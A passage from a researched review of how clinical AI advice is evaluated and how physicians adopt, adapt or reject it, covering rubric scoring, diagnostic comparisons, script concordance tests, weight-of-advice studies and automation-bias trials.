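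The rubrics limit the credit for lists, which weakens the first objection. In the atrial fibrillation case, a physician can name five further factors that bear on the decision about the blood thinner but gets credit for only three. Without such caps, the case would be worth 29 points instead of 23. The caps stop very long lists from earning ever more points, although a long list still never scores worse than a short one. Lists are also worth only 70% of the points in that case, so nobody could reach 89% on it by listing alone. If the other cases divide their points similarly, o1-preview must also have made many of the panel's preferred choices.

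Goh and colleagues' adjustment for length gives a rough idea of how much wordiness might affect scores. At the trial's rate of about 0.3 points per 100 characters, an answer 5,000 characters (about 800 words) longer than a physician's would gain 15 points, and producing the whole 48-point gap would take about 16,000 extra characters per case. These estimates extrapolate well beyond the trial's answers, and a model that includes many relevant items in each sentence may gain more points per character than a physician does.

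On these figures, writing more could account for about a third of the gap, and the true share might well be larger. The change of graders probably matters less. Even a ten-point difference between the two sets of graders would leave most of the gap unexplained, and that would be a large difference, since the trial's own graders treated one of that size as a reason to meet. Brodeur and colleagues could easily check this by having their graders re-mark some of the physicians' answers.

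The rest of the gap probably reflects a real difference in how many relevant points the answers covered. But it is unclear how many of the missing points the physicians had thought of and not written down. A physician who would always ask about a patient's wishes may not bother to type that into a research survey. The result is strong evidence that o1-preview could produce a fuller list of things to consider than a physician working under time pressure. It is much weaker evidence that o1-preview would choose better between two defensible plans, because so few points depend on that choice.

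Allenlimd also argues, less convincingly, that o1-preview's lead shrank in the experiments that tested focused judgement. One example is the six diagnostic cases from Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, on which o1-preview scored a median of 97% and unaided physicians 74%. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but o1-preview gave only one answer per case, so the comparison was too small to show that it had no lead.

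Goh and colleagues say their assisted physicians may have scored better through "verbosity alone". Brodeur and colleagues note that their experiments tested the model without a physician, included only text, and used largely cases that clinicians had tidied up, which may overstate how well a model would handle messy records.

### The emergency-room experiment

Brodeur and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids several of these problems. They randomly selected 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two attending physicians and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, read the same text from each patient's record and listed possible diagnoses for three stages of the visit. The stages were triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is; the emergency physician's assessment; and admission to a ward or intensive care. Each list was limited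 to five diagnoses, so a long list could not score higher just because of its length.

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), the preprint of the study, explains how the team hid the source of each list. Software extracted the diagnoses, spelled out the abbreviations and put everything in the same format. Two other physicians scored the lists. In the final study, they said they couldn't tell whether a person or a model had written the list in 84% and 94% of cases. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis, or something very close to it, in any position.

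| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led by 12 to 17 points at triage, much less than its 48-point lead on the management cases, but the triage comparison is much fairer. By the time patients were admitted, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Allenlimd takes this as a sign that the model's advantage fades as information accumulates. Another explanation is that the later records included the treating doctors' assessments of what was wrong. Everyone was then reading another physician's opinion, which would very likely make their lists converge.

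The experiment is good evidence that o1 could offer a useful second opinion on diagnosis. Language models have done less well on other measures of diagnostic reasoning. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study in which the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the possible diagnoses.

The Boston experiment provides little evidence about management decisions, because it checked the lists against each patient's final diagnosis. No such answer exists for whether to admit a borderline patient or send them home. Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often depend on urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the Boston study's senior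 authors, describes the model as "a second set of eyes" and adds that deploying it would not necessarily improve patients' care.

### Script concordance testing

In script concordance testing, which medical educators have used for decades, the test taker answers each question with a single rating and cannot give a list. Each question describes a patient and a diagnosis or plan under consideration, then adds one new fact. The test taker marks on a scale, usually with five steps, how the fact affects the diagnosis or plan. For example, a physician who is considering a biopsy of a lung nodule learns that the patient has advanced heart failure, and has to say whether a biopsy is now much less, slightly less, equally, slightly more or much more appropriate.

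A panel of experienced physicians answers the same questions. The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it, divided by the number who chose the most popular answer. Suppose that six of ten panellists say "much less appropriate", three say "slightly less" and one says "unchanged". The credits are then:

- Much less appropriate: 6 ÷ 6 = 1
- Slightly less appropriate: 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5
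- Unchanged: 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17

The two remaining answers earn nothing.

This formula treats disagreement among experts as legitimate and popularity as a sign of quality. Experts therefore don't get full marks. A physician who answers like a randomly chosen member of this panel will average 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17, or about 0.77, so a model's score needs comparing with experts' scores, not with 100%. The test distinguishes best between people on questions where most of the panel agrees, and worst on the most open questions. If the panel splits evenly between two answers, both earn full credit and the question can't separate the people who chose them.

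The method also ignores the reasons behind an answer, so a lucky guess gets the same score as a carefully reasoned choice of the same answer. The single panellist who chose "unchanged" may know a safer way to take the sample, or may have misread the question. The six in the majority may share an outdated habit.

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta and a co-author of the *Science* paper, led the largest test of language models by this method, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, which makes it unlikely that the models had seen the answers. The comparison groups were 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the final results for ten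 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9% and o1-preview with 58.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. On several collections, models matched or outperformed students, but they did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings.

On the management rubric, o1-preview beat GPT-4 by 41 points, but on script concordance it trailed GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, by almost six points. This reversal suggests that naming many relevant considerations is a different ability from judging how much one of them should matter, although the two tests cover different cases and some script concordance questions are about diagnosis.

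McCoy and colleagues found that the models, especially those trained to reason at length, picked the ends of the scale too often. The models also often failed to recognise when a new fact should change nothing. According to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, they treated irrelevant details as important about 90% of the time. This would be a serious fault in advice on clinical management, where much of the skill is in not overreacting to a stray finding.

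Part of the models' shortfall may come from the format. A model that answers "much less appropriate" when most of the panel chose "slightly less" has the direction right and may differ only in how it uses the word "much". Models have also been trained on many examination questions in which every detail matters, so they may give a new detail too much weight. Human scores depend on the format too. Nseir, Elkalioubie and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students*, compared script concordance with short written answers about management in more than 500 French students. In cardiology, the students averaged 13.5 out of 20 on script concordance and 11.4 on the written answers, but in gynaecology they scored lower on script concordance (10.8 against 11.4).

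All the models in McCoy's study date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how today's models would do. The study is still a useful warning that a high rubric score may not carry over to a different kind of test.

### Rating every option in advance

In the third method, researchers list the possible options before the study and ask experts to rate each one, for example from 1 for harmful to 9 for excellent. A physician's score is the panel's average rating of the option they chose, as in one study of AI advice on treating sepsis. Unlike the management rubrics, this method lowers the score for a bad choice, and physicians can't raise their score by adding more options. It also suits research on reliance, because it can show whether advice moved a physician from an option rated 4 to one rated 7, or the reverse.

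The method requires researchers to know the options in advance. That is realistic for a choice between three drugs but much less so for a discharge plan, which might combine a dozen decisions. If a physician thinks of something better than anything on the list, there is no rating for it. The ratings are also based on a written case, so they can't show whether an option suits a patient with unusual wishes unless the case includes them.

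Averages can also hide disagreement among experts. Ten experts might all consider an option mediocre and rate it 5, or five might consider it harmful and rate it 1 while the other five strongly recommend it and rate it 9. The average is 5 either way. A physician would want to know which it was, so researchers who use this method should report the spread of ratings as well as the average.

Experts can instead rate whole plans after physicians or models have written them, as in the study of Google's AMIE. This allows for plans that nobody foresaw, although the raters may favour their own habits or long answers. Saab and colleagues also had AMIE and the physicians comment on other acceptable plans and say whether they had deliberately departed from a guideline. Those answers can help a rater tell whether the respondent chose between alternatives or considered only one.

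A model can explain well why a decision is difficult and still reach a conclusion that a physician disagrees with. In *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's problem, a physician reviewed the conclusions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 20 especially ambiguous cases. The physician agreed with the median rating of an expert panel in only six cases and with GPT-5.4's rating in ten. But they gave GPT-5.4's description of the uncertainty at least four points out of five in all 20 cases, including the ten where they disagreed with its conclusion. Those ten would have counted as failures if only the final choice had been scored.

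## When do physicians adopt, adapt or reject the advice?

Physicians adopt, adapt and reject AI advice, and the same physician may adopt one recommendation and ignore the next. They tend to give advice more weight when they are unsure of their own answer or when the advice warns of a danger they had underestimated. When choosing between treatments, many move towards the advice without fully adopting it, which makes its influence harder to measure.

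### Weight of advice

Research on advice usually follows a simple procedure. A person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and may then change their own. If the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) ÷ (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a physician plans to give a patient 500 mL of fluid, the AI recommends 1,500 mL, and the physician gives 1,000 mL. The weight is (1,000 − 500) ÷ (1,500 − 500), or 0.5, because the physician moved halfway toward the AI's recommendation. The weight would be 0 if the physician still gave 500 mL and 1 if the physician gave 1,500 mL.

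The formula does not work for choices that do not lie on a scale. If a physician plans a biopsy, the AI recommends a PET scan and the physician settles on repeat imaging, there are no numbers to subtract. Numbering the plans 1, 2 and 3 would not help, because the result would depend on which plan got which number. Researchers can instead count how often physicians switch to the recommended option, but then a physician who took half the advice is counted the same as one who took none.

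Even for doses, the weight of advice does not show whether physicians should have followed the advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 physicians to prescribe fluid and a blood pressure drug for a mannequin in a simulated ward, before and after seeing recommendations that the researchers had made up. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. But the weight of advice did not differ significantly between unsafe and safe recommendations. It also does not show how much the dose changed, because it measures only the fraction of the distance that a physician moved towards the recommended dose. A physician who moves a tenth of the way towards a massive overdose may do more harm than one who moves all the way to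 a sensible dose.

### How much weight physicians give

People usually give advice too little weight. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The usual benchmark is 0.5, which means averaging your own estimate with the adviser's, because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of their errors. If the true risk is 10% and two people guess 6% and 16%, their average of 11% is closer than either guess. The benchmark assumes that the adviser is about as accurate as the person asking, so a more accurate adviser deserves more than half the weight.

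Information about the adviser made the most difference to how far people followed advice. They moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. When the description was neutral, people also gave more weight to advice on subjective or uncertain questions than on questions with one correct answer. Physicians might therefore be more open to advice on management than on diagnosis. However, most of these experiments used students or online volunteers and tasks such as guessing the number of coins in a jar.

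Physicians give somewhat more weight to a validated algorithm. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, asked 157 general practitioners (GPs) in England to estimate the chance of bowel cancer in 20 written cases. For each case, the GPs then saw an established risk calculator's estimate and could revise their own. Their first estimates differed from the calculator's by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and the GPs moved about 10 points towards the calculator's estimate. The mean weight of advice was 0.54.

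That average describes few of the actual answers. Only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6, and in more than half of their answers the GPs either ignored the calculator (29%) or adopted its figure outright (27%). A hospital that knew only the average might wrongly conclude that physicians usually blend the advice with their own judgement.

In Pálfi and colleagues' study of 157 GPs, those who were more certain of their first estimate changed it less. The further the calculator's figure was from their own, the more the GPs changed their estimates, although the effect tapered off as the gap widened. By contrast, experienced GPs in an earlier interview study that Pálfi and colleagues cite said they ignored a risk calculator when it conflicted with their own judgement. Half of the 157 GPs had also read how researchers developed and tested the calculator, including that it distinguished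 patients with cancer from those without about 90% of the time, but this made no clear difference to how much they changed their estimates.

GPs often change their risk estimate without changing their decision. *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022) analyses the same GPs' ratings of how likely they were to refer each patient urgently to a specialist. The calculator changed the GPs' inclination to refer 26% of the time, but reversed the decision only 3% of the time. English guidance recommends referral at a risk of 3% or higher, so a GP whose estimate falls from 30% to 15% should still refer. The decisions did become more consistent with that threshold. The calculator had most influence when the GP had underestimated the risk. Kostopoulou and colleagues had predicted this because GPs worry more about missing a cancer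 than about making an unnecessary referral.

Physicians may also give advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a colleague. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022), in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, asked 283 palliative care staff, about half of them doctors, to estimate patients' chances of surviving two weeks. Everyone received the same advice, but a random half believed it came from an algorithm and the rest believed it came from a clinician in another profession. Doctors gave it a weight of 0.40 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.27 when they thought it came from a nurse. Only the algorithm group read that the source was as accurate as a doctor or nurse, which made the comparison slightly uneven. Doctors might also have given a senior colleague's advice more weight than a nurse's.

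Physicians' ratings of how useful they found the advice are a poor measure of its influence. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 86 intensive care doctors in which AI suggestions shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 mL an hour. Some suggestions came with an explanation of which facts about the patient had mattered most. Neither the doctors' ratings of how useful these explanations were nor their general attitude to AI correlated with how closely they followed the suggestions.

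All of these tools gave the physician a number, whereas a language model usually gives a recommendation in prose, with reasons. The physician can also reply to the model.

### The chest-pain study

Ethan Goh, who led the two GPT-4 trials described earlier, also tested whether physicians would change an answer they had already given. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of an actor playing a retired patient who had felt oddly tired and short of breath after a walk. The patient had recovered after a few minutes' rest and did not think it was a big deal. An electrocardiogram showed subtle changes.

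The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions about risk and treatment. After each of the first two, they read an answer GPT-4 had produced in advance. After each of the last two, they could ask GPT-4 their own questions. They could then revise their choice. The researchers also wanted to know whether advice would worsen any racial or gender bias, so half of the physicians saw a white man as the patient and half saw a Black woman.

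| Patient in the video | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

Both groups improved by about 18 percentage points, or roughly 0.7 of a question per physician, so the advice did not widen the gap between them. The physicians were willing to change their minds. Much of the improvement came from the first question, about what to do with the patient that day. Before seeing the advice, 62% chose a stress test within two or three days and 26% chose a return visit in a week. Only six physicians (12%) chose the answer scored as correct, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

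The study used a single vignette and measured whether physicians moved towards answers that the researchers had already judged correct, so it could not show what physicians do when GPT-4 recommends one defensible plan and they prefer another. Every physician received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question again. However, a second look alone seems unlikely to have moved many physicians to an answer that only six had chosen at first.

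The benefit also depended on the version of the model. GPT-4 gave consistent answers during the 2023 study, but when Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which most physicians had originally chosen. Physicians who followed that advice would have gained nothing on the first question, and the six who had been right might have switched to a wrong answer.

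In their conversations with GPT-4 on the last two questions, many physicians pasted in the case or the question. Some used it to check a belief, for example by asking whether they were right that a particular drug was unsafe for the patient. Others challenged it by asking why it had left out a drug they expected to see. But the multiple-choice format recorded only whether physicians kept or switched their answer, so those who accepted part of the advice had no way to show it.

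### The sepsis experiment

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions that leave more room for compromise. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall too low to supply the organs. Physicians can raise blood pressure with fluid, with vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels) or with both, but too much fluid can flood the lungs. One of the six cases was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and a blood pressure of 71/53. She had already received a litre of fluid, and faint crackling in her lungs might have meant she could not take much more.

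The AI system in this experiment searched the records of past intensive care patients for the 100 who most resembled the current one, grouped them by treatment and recommended the treatment with the lowest death rate. It was not a language model. It chose among twelve plans, which combined four options for fluid with three for vasopressors. In the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the treatments physicians had given. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and for those whose plausible treatments differed widely. The researchers chose complex cases of this kind for the experiment.

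Between October and December 2025, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each chose treatments for four to six of the patients. They had 14 to 16 plans to choose from for each patient, because the researchers had added some conditional ones, such as giving fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the fluid did not work. Five experts had already rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). The one to four highest-rated plans for each patient counted as optimal. For 28 of the 88 plans, the experts' ratings differed so much that the experts had to agree on a score through discussion.

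Each physician decided one randomly chosen case without advice. For the other cases, they saw advice in one of three formats, assigned at random.

| Format | What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | The plan with the lowest estimated death rate | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | Two or three plans with low estimated death rates | 47.9% | 31.2% |
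| Options to avoid | One to three plans with the highest estimated death rates | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | The case only | 47.1% | – |

These were hard decisions. Unaided physicians chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different plans for the same patient, and fewer than half of their choices were optimal.

No format led to significantly better or worse decisions than having no advice. The single recommendation had the largest benefit, at 9 percentage points above the unaided rate, but after correction for multiple comparisons this difference could be due to chance. The benefit looked even smaller in the analysis that Sivaraman and colleagues had planned in advance, which used the full range of expert ratings. The single recommendation did lead to significantly better decisions than showing options to avoid.

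The researchers had expected the opposite, because a list of options leaves the physician more to decide. But some physicians found the lists distracting, and one wrote, "It is frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence." Of those shown options to avoid, 23 said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. Some of that advice was also harmful. When the system listed a good treatment as one to avoid, the share of physicians choosing it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

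### Advice adaptation

The single recommendation was optimal in about a third of decisions, so physicians could not have reached 56.3% by following it every time. They chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen the recommendation.

Many of the other choices were neighbouring plans, which matched the recommendation on either fluid or vasopressors and differed by one step on the other. Sivaraman and colleagues call choosing such a plan "advice adaptation". With advice, the share of neighbouring plans rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when it was good. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is unlikely to be. When the recommendation was poor, neighbouring plans were much more likely than distant ones to be optimal.

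For the woman with the kidney infection, the single recommendation raised the share of physicians choosing a conditional plan by 24 percentage points. The system could not have recommended such a plan, because none of its twelve options was conditional. Across the cases, physicians tended to accept its advice on fluid but change its advice on vasopressors, perhaps because the right amount of fluid is less certain.

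Sivaraman and colleagues think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. One physician reported spending more time on the case because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." Physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely than the others to say the AI had made them second-guess their plan. Such reassessment resembles the "time out" that might explain part of the gain in the GPT-4 management trial. But only seven physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and the intensive care doctors in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment were poor judges of what had influenced them.

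The physicians may not have recognised poor advice at all. Some may simply have moved one step towards any recommendation. When the advice was good, nearly half of unaided choices were already one step from it, so this habit would have taken those physicians to the recommended plan and reduced the share of neighbouring plans. When the advice was poor, most physicians would have started further away, and one step would have taken some of them to a neighbouring plan. The habit would therefore produce the same pattern without any judgement about quality, and would also explain why physicians were about as likely to adopt a poor recommendation unchanged as a good one. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by recording each physician's plan before showing the advice, which this experiment did not do.

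The physicians' result can also look better than it is when compared with the 31.8% rate for always following the advice. That comparison shows that they did not follow the system blindly, but they could have avoided its mistakes by ignoring it. The unaided rate of 47.1% is a fairer baseline for judging whether the advice helped, and the physicians' result did not differ significantly from it.

Partial acceptance appears to be common outside this experiment. In the Kenyan trial that measured patient outcomes, clinicians followed more than half of the red alerts only in part. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier sepsis study by some of the same researchers, the clinicians who found the AI most useful treated it as additional evidence to consider alongside their own assessment. Studies that record only whether a physician followed the advice would miss much of this influence.

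It is uncertain how far the result applies to language models. A physician could ask a model why it recommends more fluid, or mention the crackling in the patient's lungs and get a revised plan. That might make the advice easier to adapt, but a fluent defence of a poor recommendation might persuade a physician to accept all of it.

### The PreA trial

In busy Chinese hospitals, specialists often see patients who arrive without a referral letter. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model. PreA interviews these patients in the waiting room, then writes a report with their history, possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatments. The trial ran at two hospitals in western China from February to April 2025, with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. Two-thirds of the patients,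 chosen at random, used PreA, and half of those had help from staff.

Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used PreA without help and 4.4 minutes for patients who had not used it. Tao and colleagues looked for signs that physicians were adopting the chatbot's conclusions, which such time pressure might well encourage. They trained a program to distinguish the notes of physicians who had received a report from the notes of those who had not. It did no better than chance on a sample of 876 notes, and the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments did not differ significantly between the two groups.

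Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that physicians did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. It is good evidence that they did not paste its text into their notes, but the trial made that difficult by showing the report only on the patient's phone. A physician could still have taken a diagnosis from the report and written it in the usual style. If that happened with one patient in ten, a program trained on a few hundred notes might not detect it.

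Other results are consistent with PreA having more influence. Its reports and the physicians' notes agreed on the diagnosis in 67% of cases and on tests in 71%. They disagreed in fewer than 6%, and in the rest the physician had left that part of the note blank. The physicians may have adopted PreA's conclusions or reached the same ones independently. To find out, the researchers could have had PreA interview some patients without showing the physician its report, and then measured how often the two agreed. Of the 111 specialists, 72 rated PreA useful or very useful for their decisions, and 63 of those 72 particularly valued its diagnostic suggestions, so the suggestions probably affected at least some of their decisions.

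*Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment that compared decisions directly, did find an effect. Some patients, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot before an appointment. The chatbot tended to steer patients away from medication and towards diagnostic tests, and the decisions made at their appointments shifted in the same directions. PreA may have had no such consistent leaning. If its reports led to one more test for one patient and one fewer for another, the average number of tests would stay the same even though both decisions had changed.

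## What happens when the advice is wrong?

Wrong advice makes physicians less accurate, even when they have studied the weaknesses of language models and are free to ignore the advice. Researchers have shown this with questions that have a known answer, mostly about diagnosis, because they need an answer key to count errors. The evidence on how physicians treat bad advice about open questions is indirect and mixed.

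### Deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice

The clearest test with a language model took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 and was published in *NEJM AI*. Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and was free to consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary references. For a random half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the same publisher.

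*Trust or Verify?* (2025), Lahore University of Management Sciences' registration of the trial, sets out scoring rules that closely resemble those of Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. Physicians averaged 84.9% when their advice contained no inserted errors and 73.3% when it did. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (interval in the preprint 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given the flawed advice also chose the right final diagnosis less often, scoring 76.1% against 90.5%.

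The harm on the three flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because that figure is an average over all six cases. If physicians in both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the loss on the flawed ones was about 28 points. If the roughly 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, those who did consult it lost about 40 points. Both figures are rough upper estimates, because physicians who noticed an error may have stopped using the good advice too, and some of the loss would then have come from the unaltered cases.

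The trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines two kinds of loss. Some physicians may have abandoned a diagnosis they would have got right alone, and they would have been better off without ChatGPT. Others would have missed the diagnosis anyway and did not get the help that correct advice gave their colleagues.

The trial also had no untrained group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, that the trial shows training did not prevent the effect, but not whether training reduced it. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a different remedy.

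Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but a score cannot show why a physician accepted an error. Some physicians may have deferred to ChatGPT without thinking, while others may have read its reasons and found them convincing, as they might have with a mistaken colleague. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. So at least part of the problem is that physicians take advice from any source when they are unsure.

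### Right answers gained and lost

Studies that insert errors into AI advice show the harm bad advice can do, but not whether that harm outweighs the benefit of good advice in ordinary use. Answering that question requires physicians' answers before and after they see advice that is wrong only as often as the model normally is. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected such answers from 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. All but three had finished their training.

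Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly about diagnosis and treatment. After answering each one, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, and could then keep or change their answer. CORA is a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook. Its answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, so a hospital can run it on its own computers. Llama-4 Scout is older and weaker than the leading models of December 2026.

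| First answer | Right after advice | Wrong after advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% (521 of 736) to 82.6% (608 of 736). They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

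A system that is usually right can produce a gain like this even if physicians cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Chanda and colleagues therefore calculated two reliance rates, using only decisions in which the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right:

- Adopting correct advice: of the 171 times the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, the physician switched to CORA's answer 110 times (64.3%).
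- Keeping a correct answer: of the 48 times the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, the physician held firm 31 times (64.6%).

Someone who always followed CORA would score 100% on the first rate and 0% on the second, and someone who never changed an answer would score the reverse. The physicians scored well above zero on both, so they were using some judgement about when to follow the advice. But when CORA wrongly contradicted a right answer, they still gave up that answer about a third of the time.

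CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so physicians would have scored five points higher by copying it every time. But they would also have abandoned all 48 of the right answers that it contradicted, instead of 17. Average accuracy gives those losses the same weight as corrections elsewhere, even though treating several rashes correctly does not make up for missing a melanoma.

Physicians abandoned 23 right answers in total, including these 17. In the other six cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's first answer but the physician switched anyway, perhaps by accident or because of something in the cited passages.

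All 110 corrections came when CORA was right. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong, no physician reached the right answer on a second look. This suggests that the corrections resulted mostly from the content of the advice and little from reconsidering the question. The evidence is incomplete, because those 44 decisions probably involved harder questions, CORA may have confirmed some of the mistakes, and no group reconsidered its answers without advice.

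The two rates can be very different with another kind of AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to rate pictures of skin lesions from benign (0) to malignant (100), before and after seeing an AI rating. They made the AI wrong in 5 of the 24 cases and told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate. The dermatologists adopted correct advice only 10% of the time (139 of 1,384) and kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong 86% of the time (487 of 569). Their accuracy improved by about one percentage point.

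Part of the contrast comes from the scoring. A rating for a malignant lesion counted as correct only if it was above 60. A dermatologist who started at 30, saw an AI rating of 80 and moved to 55 had gone halfway towards the advice but was counted as not adopting it. The AI also gave only a rating, without reasons or sources, so specialists who trusted their own judgement had little reason to change their minds. Dermatologists with more experience relied on it less.

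### Citations that seemed to support the answer

Before making a final choice, the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged whether each passage CORA cited supported its answer. The table splits the two reliance rates by those judgements.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice when first wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
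| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer unless a citation seemed to support it, in which case they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Paying attention to the citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most raters found a supportive citation and on 66% of the others. But a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is correct. Suppose a question asks how to treat rosacea, a common facial rash, in a pregnant patient. A textbook passage that recommends doxycycline for rosacea may seem to support that choice, although doctors generally avoid the drug in pregnancy. Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. That assumes the examination key was right and up to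 date, which is usually but not always the case.

The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain because they rest on only 23 decisions. If physicians had kept their own answer in three more of them, the rate would have been 48% instead of 35%, and the published interval runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those whom the answer had already persuaded may have read the passages more generously. In that case, the change of mind would at least partly explain the rating, rather than the reverse.

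Conditions in a clinic may be worse or better than in this study. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, and a famous name might make a weak citation more convincing. They also used only questions for which the search software rated the evidence it found as sufficient, fewer than half of those in the question bank. But a physician in a clinic can open the source and read the text around the cited passage, or check the passage against another source.

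*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. In three of them, clinicians were more likely to accept wrong advice when it came with an explanation. In two others, explanations of wrong advice made clinicians trust the AI less, presumably because they exposed the mistake.

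### Earlier evidence from radiology

The best-known demonstration of automation bias in medical AI is a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), summarised by Sánchez. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

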